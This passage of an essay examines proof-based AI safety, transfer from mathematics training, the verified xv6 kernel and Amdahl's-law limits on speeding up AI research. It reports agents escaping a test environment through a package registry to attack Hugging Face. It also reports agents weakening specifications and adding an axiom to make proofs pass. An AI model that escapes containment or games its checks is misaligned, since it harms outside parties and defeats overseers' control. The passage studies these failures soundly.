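If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, this guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1%, and a better proof would barely lower that bound.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a package registry, a server that supplied software to the environment. According to Kang and Kim, tests of the environment had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same description of the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

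An agent's world model can't include everything, because it has to fit inside the world it describes, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires only that the model cover every effect relevant to safety, if possible by assuming the worst about uncertain parts. Assuming the worst could have helped in July. If the model had allowed the registry to send anything anywhere, the safety proof would have failed, and the developers would have had a reason to look at the registry. But as a model includes more worst-case assumptions, fewer useful systems can be proved safe.

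The approach suits systems like the spacecraft controllers mentioned earlier, because well-tested equations describe most of what matters. It's much harder to apply to a chatbot. A proof that it never misleads its users would need a formal definition of "mislead" and an accurate model of how people interpret what they read.

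## How much of AI research can proof checking reach?

Automated mathematics could speed up AI research even if no system ever proves anything about itself. In the strongest version of this idea, a model that gets better at formal proof also gets better at reasoning in general, which speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better provers. This depends on whether skill at proof carries over to other subjects. Provers could also speed up AI research more directly by taking over the parts that a proof can settle, though this is limited by how much of the work is provable.

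### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Training on mathematics can improve a model's performance in other subjects, but the training method matters a lot. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't made similar gains in other subjects. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

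| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

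The programming result is the most relevant to AI research. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8.

Some of the other gains probably come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. A base model often loses marks because it doesn't answer in the expected format, and almost any practice with questions and answers can fix that. Both trained copies gained more than 50 points on planning without having practised it, so much of that gain may come from format. The score for following instructions hardly changed after reinforcement learning.

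Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point, and found that reinforcement learning moved it much less than imitation did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens attempts the model already makes, whereas imitation pulls the model towards another model's way of writing.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that mathematics isn't a uniquely useful subject to train on. In *When Domains Interact*, reinforcement learning in any of the subjects tested raised a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems by about 20 points. Skill at logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model trained on them. Results for science fell in between.

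*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the effect of the problems a model trains on from the effect of the kind of reward it gets. Training on ordinary chat requests with a learned grader improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. But open-ended tasks improved much more with a learned grader, and their gains from an automatic check levelled off whatever the model trained on. The models were small and gave single answers, so the result may not hold for large ones. If it does, it weakens the case for the longer route, since much of a researcher's work is open-ended.

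### Do formal rewards carry over too?

None of those experiments used a proof checker as the reward. A correct final answer is a much weaker test than a valid proof. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used formal tools to check the individual steps of models' reasoning. The tools disproved 39% of the steps where the final answer was right and 52% where it was wrong. Some of these failures may come from translating the steps into formal language, but rewarding only the final answer leaves room for bad reasoning.

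Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, rewarded the steps themselves. Their system, Proof-R1, works on logic problems whose premises come in both ordinary language and formal logic. At each step the model names the premises it is using, a rule of inference and a conclusion. A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together, then gets those premises along with the opposite of the conclusion. If no way exists, the conclusion follows. The step earns:

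- 0 if it is malformed
- 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow
- 0.3 if it follows, but the model named the wrong rule or made no real progress
- 1 if it passes every check

When the final answer is right, only the steps it depends on get credit. This scoring can reward good steps even when a later one fails, which a single verdict on the whole proof can't do.

Proof-R1 made four models more accurate on the benchmark they trained on and on two others, but all three benchmarks test logic, so the result shows transfer only to similar problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports slightly broader transfer. A model trained to find counterexamples, which a program checked, improved from 83% to 88% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training by imitation alone brought no improvement. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, because the model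 could already format its answers for this test, but the transfer is still from one kind of mathematics to another.

Cao and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They trained one model to reason in words and another to mix its reasoning with formal checks, then gave both 500 problems in each of three areas. The model with checks solved 291 logic problems against the other's 219, 243 mathematics problems against 163, and 213 general problems against 166. It could run its solver and code during the test, so its higher scores don't show that it had become better at reasoning without them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward for correctness again came from matching the final answer.

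There is also some evidence that training on formal proof does not carry over to other reasoning. *FATE* (2025), which introduced the algebra benchmarks FATE-H and FATE-X, found that general reasoning models were much better than specialised provers at mathematics in ordinary language. The models differed in many other ways, so formal training may not be the cause. But if practice with Lean greatly improved mathematical reasoning in general, the provers would probably have done better. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, a model rewarded for complete Lean proofs ended up less accurate than one rewarded for final answers.

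There is decent evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with programming and science, but it comes from studies that reward correct answers. None of them trains a model with rewards from Lean and then tests it on tasks like those in AI research.

### Proving an operating system correct

Software is the most promising area for the direct route, because a program is already a precise object and AI research depends on a lot of software. The most impressive example from 2026 is a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), two researchers at MIT describe how they directed Claude agents to prove the correctness of its kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and running programs. (It has nothing to do with Lean's kernel.)

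The operating system's kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel, though software generated about a fifth of them. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the theory behind it, and cost under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions plus the rent of several cloud machines.

The proof implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for every possible order in which the processor's eight cores do their work, and after a power cut at any moment. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

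The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program grep. One kernel bug involved the command that stops a running process. Each process has a number, and unused slots in the kernel's process table have the number 0. Asking xv6 to stop process 0 therefore marked an empty slot as "stopped", and the next process to use that slot died immediately. The bug broke none of the kernel's internal rules, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed it only when they wrote down what the command was supposed to do.

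They later had an agent move the whole proof to Lean, where it was about half as long and took a fifth of the time to check.

Provers can also look for bugs in ordinary code without verifying a whole system. Mistral trained its free prover, Leanstral 1.5, mainly for mathematics, but according to The Decoder, the company says the model also scanned 57 open-source projects and found five previously unknown bugs. One was an overflow, where a number gets too large for the space the program has set aside for it. This is a small sign that skill at formal mathematics carries over to code, but the figures are Mistral's own, and five bugs are hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the model raised.

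### Why is the specification still hard?

Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to state formally what "correct" means. This statement is the specification, and it is easy to leave something out. Suppose that a sorting program only has to return a list in increasing order:

```lean
def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (cheat xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
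```

The function `cheat` ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that every item in the result is at most as large as the items after it, which is true because the list is empty. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Specifications have the same problem as formal statements of theorems, but they are usually far longer. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in a few lines using Mathlib's definitions. The statement of the main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions from Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project, about 70% as many lines as the kernel itself. It also depends on a separate description of the processor, which is more than 21,000 lines long. The total is still far less than 1.6 million lines, and most of it describes hardware, so other projects could reuse that part.

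A specification also has to match the real machine, which no proof can establish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their description of the hardware with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip design. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. In one, their model of the disk carried out requests in the order it received them, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and then had to revise the proof.

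#### What did the agents need help with?

The agents were good at proving things once they had a clear specification, but bad at choosing the concepts to write one with. For the file system, they first wrote every specification in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish. After the researchers made them introduce files, directories and directory trees as concepts, the agents completed the proofs.

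When a goal was too vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to it. For three of the hardest parts, the researchers threw away two attempts before the third succeeded. One agent changed the code of xv6 and added an axiom to get past a bug it hadn't recognised. Agents also weakened specifications to make them easier to prove, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told the agents which files they could change.

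One mistake remained until late in the project. A theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every reboot started from a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't show this. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

They typed 6,058 instructions to the agents, about three times as much text as their paper. Most were short requests to finish a proof, and they used the long ones to settle design questions.

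The work needed for later changes also suggests that specifications are harder than proofs. Each time the researchers changed xv6, the compiled program changed and many proofs broke. An agent typically repaired them in 35 minutes, with two instructions from a person. The slowest repair took 12 hours and was for a change that affected a specification as well as the code.

### Which parts of AI research could a proof settle?

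AI research includes some work of this provable kind, but also a lot of work that depends on experiments or judgement:

| How to settle it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Proof | Whether a rewritten routine computes the same function as the old one; whether a training method converges under stated assumptions; whether a sandbox stops a program from changing files |
| Experiment | Whether a new model design learns better; which mixture of training data works best; how much time a change saves on real chips |
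| Judgement | Which idea deserves an expensive training run; whether a benchmark measures anything useful; whether a model is safe enough to release |

Even provable tasks can be hard to specify. Developers often rewrite the routines that multiply large tables of numbers, because small savings there add up over a long training run. Computers round the results of these calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A routine that adds in a different order can therefore be correct for exact numbers without matching the old one digit for digit. A useful specification has to limit the difference, and only experiments can show how much the training can tolerate.

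Theorems about training have a similar gap. A proof that a method reaches the best solution usually relies on assumptions about the function it minimises, and a large language model's loss function may not satisfy them. Lean can verify the theorem, but it can't verify that the theorem applies to that model.

Some claims about a program's speed can be proved. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) used Lean to verify a program that decides whether Linux should accept certain pieces of code. The unverified program it replaces had 13 bugs, some of which could let unsafe code through. They proved that the running time of their version grows at most in proportion to the size of its input, but they had to measure both programs to show that theirs is 1.3 times as fast.

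Sandboxes may be the most useful target for AI companies, which run agents they don't fully trust. The xv6 proof covers a simple sandbox, in which a program can't change a file unless it was given access to that file beforehand. But the proof models a machine with only processor cores, memory, serial ports, a disk and interrupt hardware. The modeled machine has no network, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a network service in July.

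Many research tasks mix all three kinds of work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to label the steps of written proofs and train a grader on those labels. They suggest that this method could extend to open-ended tasks with some checkable parts. Code tests or scientific simulators might then provide the exact checks. If that worked, proof checking would have contributed a training method that doesn't need Lean.

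### What if a tenth of the work became instant?

Suppose that a share f of the work in AI research is provable and that AI systems do this part s times as fast as before. If the whole used to take one unit of time, the provable part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. The speed-up of the whole is therefore

> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it speeds up. If a tenth of the work became instant, f would be 0.1 and f/s would be 0, so the whole would run 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. A 12-month project would take 10.8 months.

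| Provable share | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

Perfect provers would double the speed of AI research only if half of the work could be done by proof. The real share is unknown, and the one-tenth figure is only an illustration, but half seems far too high for a field that relies heavily on training runs.

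The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but that could change if proofs took much less effort. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would have been willing to repair the xv6 proof after every recompilation, so agents made it practical to do a kind of project that hardly anyone would have attempted. AI companies might likewise verify software that they now only test, and lose fewer training runs to hidden bugs. That would shorten the experimental part of the work, which the calculation treats as fixed.

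### The case for general reasoning

Optimists about formal mathematics can accept all of this and still expect it to help with the parts of AI research that can't be proved. Christian Szegedy argued for building a superhuman mathematician on the grounds that its skill would carry over to other subjects. On this view, the model practises in Lean, and the benefit comes when it plans experiments, writes code and spots mistakes in an argument.

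Amdahl's law supports the first half of this reply. If a tenth of the work is provable, making the other nine tenths just 12.5% faster would save as much time as making the provable tenth instant, since 0.9/1.125 + 0.1 = 0.9. A modest improvement in general reasoning could therefore matter more than a perfect prover.

It is unclear whether training with Lean would produce that improvement. Huan and colleagues' programming result is the best evidence for it here, but they rewarded correct answers rather than checked proofs. Training directly on code might also help more for the same computing time, and *Where and What to Reward?* gives some reason to think that a learned grader would help more with research planning and other open-ended work. Lean's advantage should be greatest where an argument is long and a single wrong step ruins it. Some research depends on such arguments, but a bad choice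 of experiment usually isn't a logical error that Lean could catch.

### Would faster research lead to still faster research?

If provers speed up only the provable tenth of AI research, the gain comes once. Suppose each new generation of models takes 12 months of research. With instant proofs, it would take 10.8 months. The next generation may contain a far better prover, but the one after it will still take 10.8 months, because the provable work already takes no time.

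For the gains to build on each other, each generation has to speed up the rest of the work too. Suppose that 3 of the 12 months go to a training run that can't be shortened, and that each generation makes the other 9 months of work 20% faster. Successive generations then take 12, 10.5, 9.3 and 8.2 months. The time never falls below 3 months, so research never gets more than four times as fast as at the start. In practice, better algorithms might shorten the training run, though developers would need more training runs to find out which algorithms work. If good ideas also get harder to find, the 20% speedup will shrink, much as the gains levelled off for provers that train on their own problems.

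The xv6 project shows how hard it is to measure any of this. Its researchers published unusually detailed records of how long the agents worked and how often people stepped in, taken from their own logs with about 9% of the sessions missing. But nobody did the same proof without agents, so a speed-up can't be calculated from the records. The project also verified an operating system, which isn't AI research.

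To measure how much training on formal proof speeds up AI research, a company would need to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they received rewards from Lean, give them to comparable research teams, and see which team made faster progress. A rise in the company's overall research speed wouldn't show this effect separately, because its models also improve through training on code, ordinary text and human feedback.
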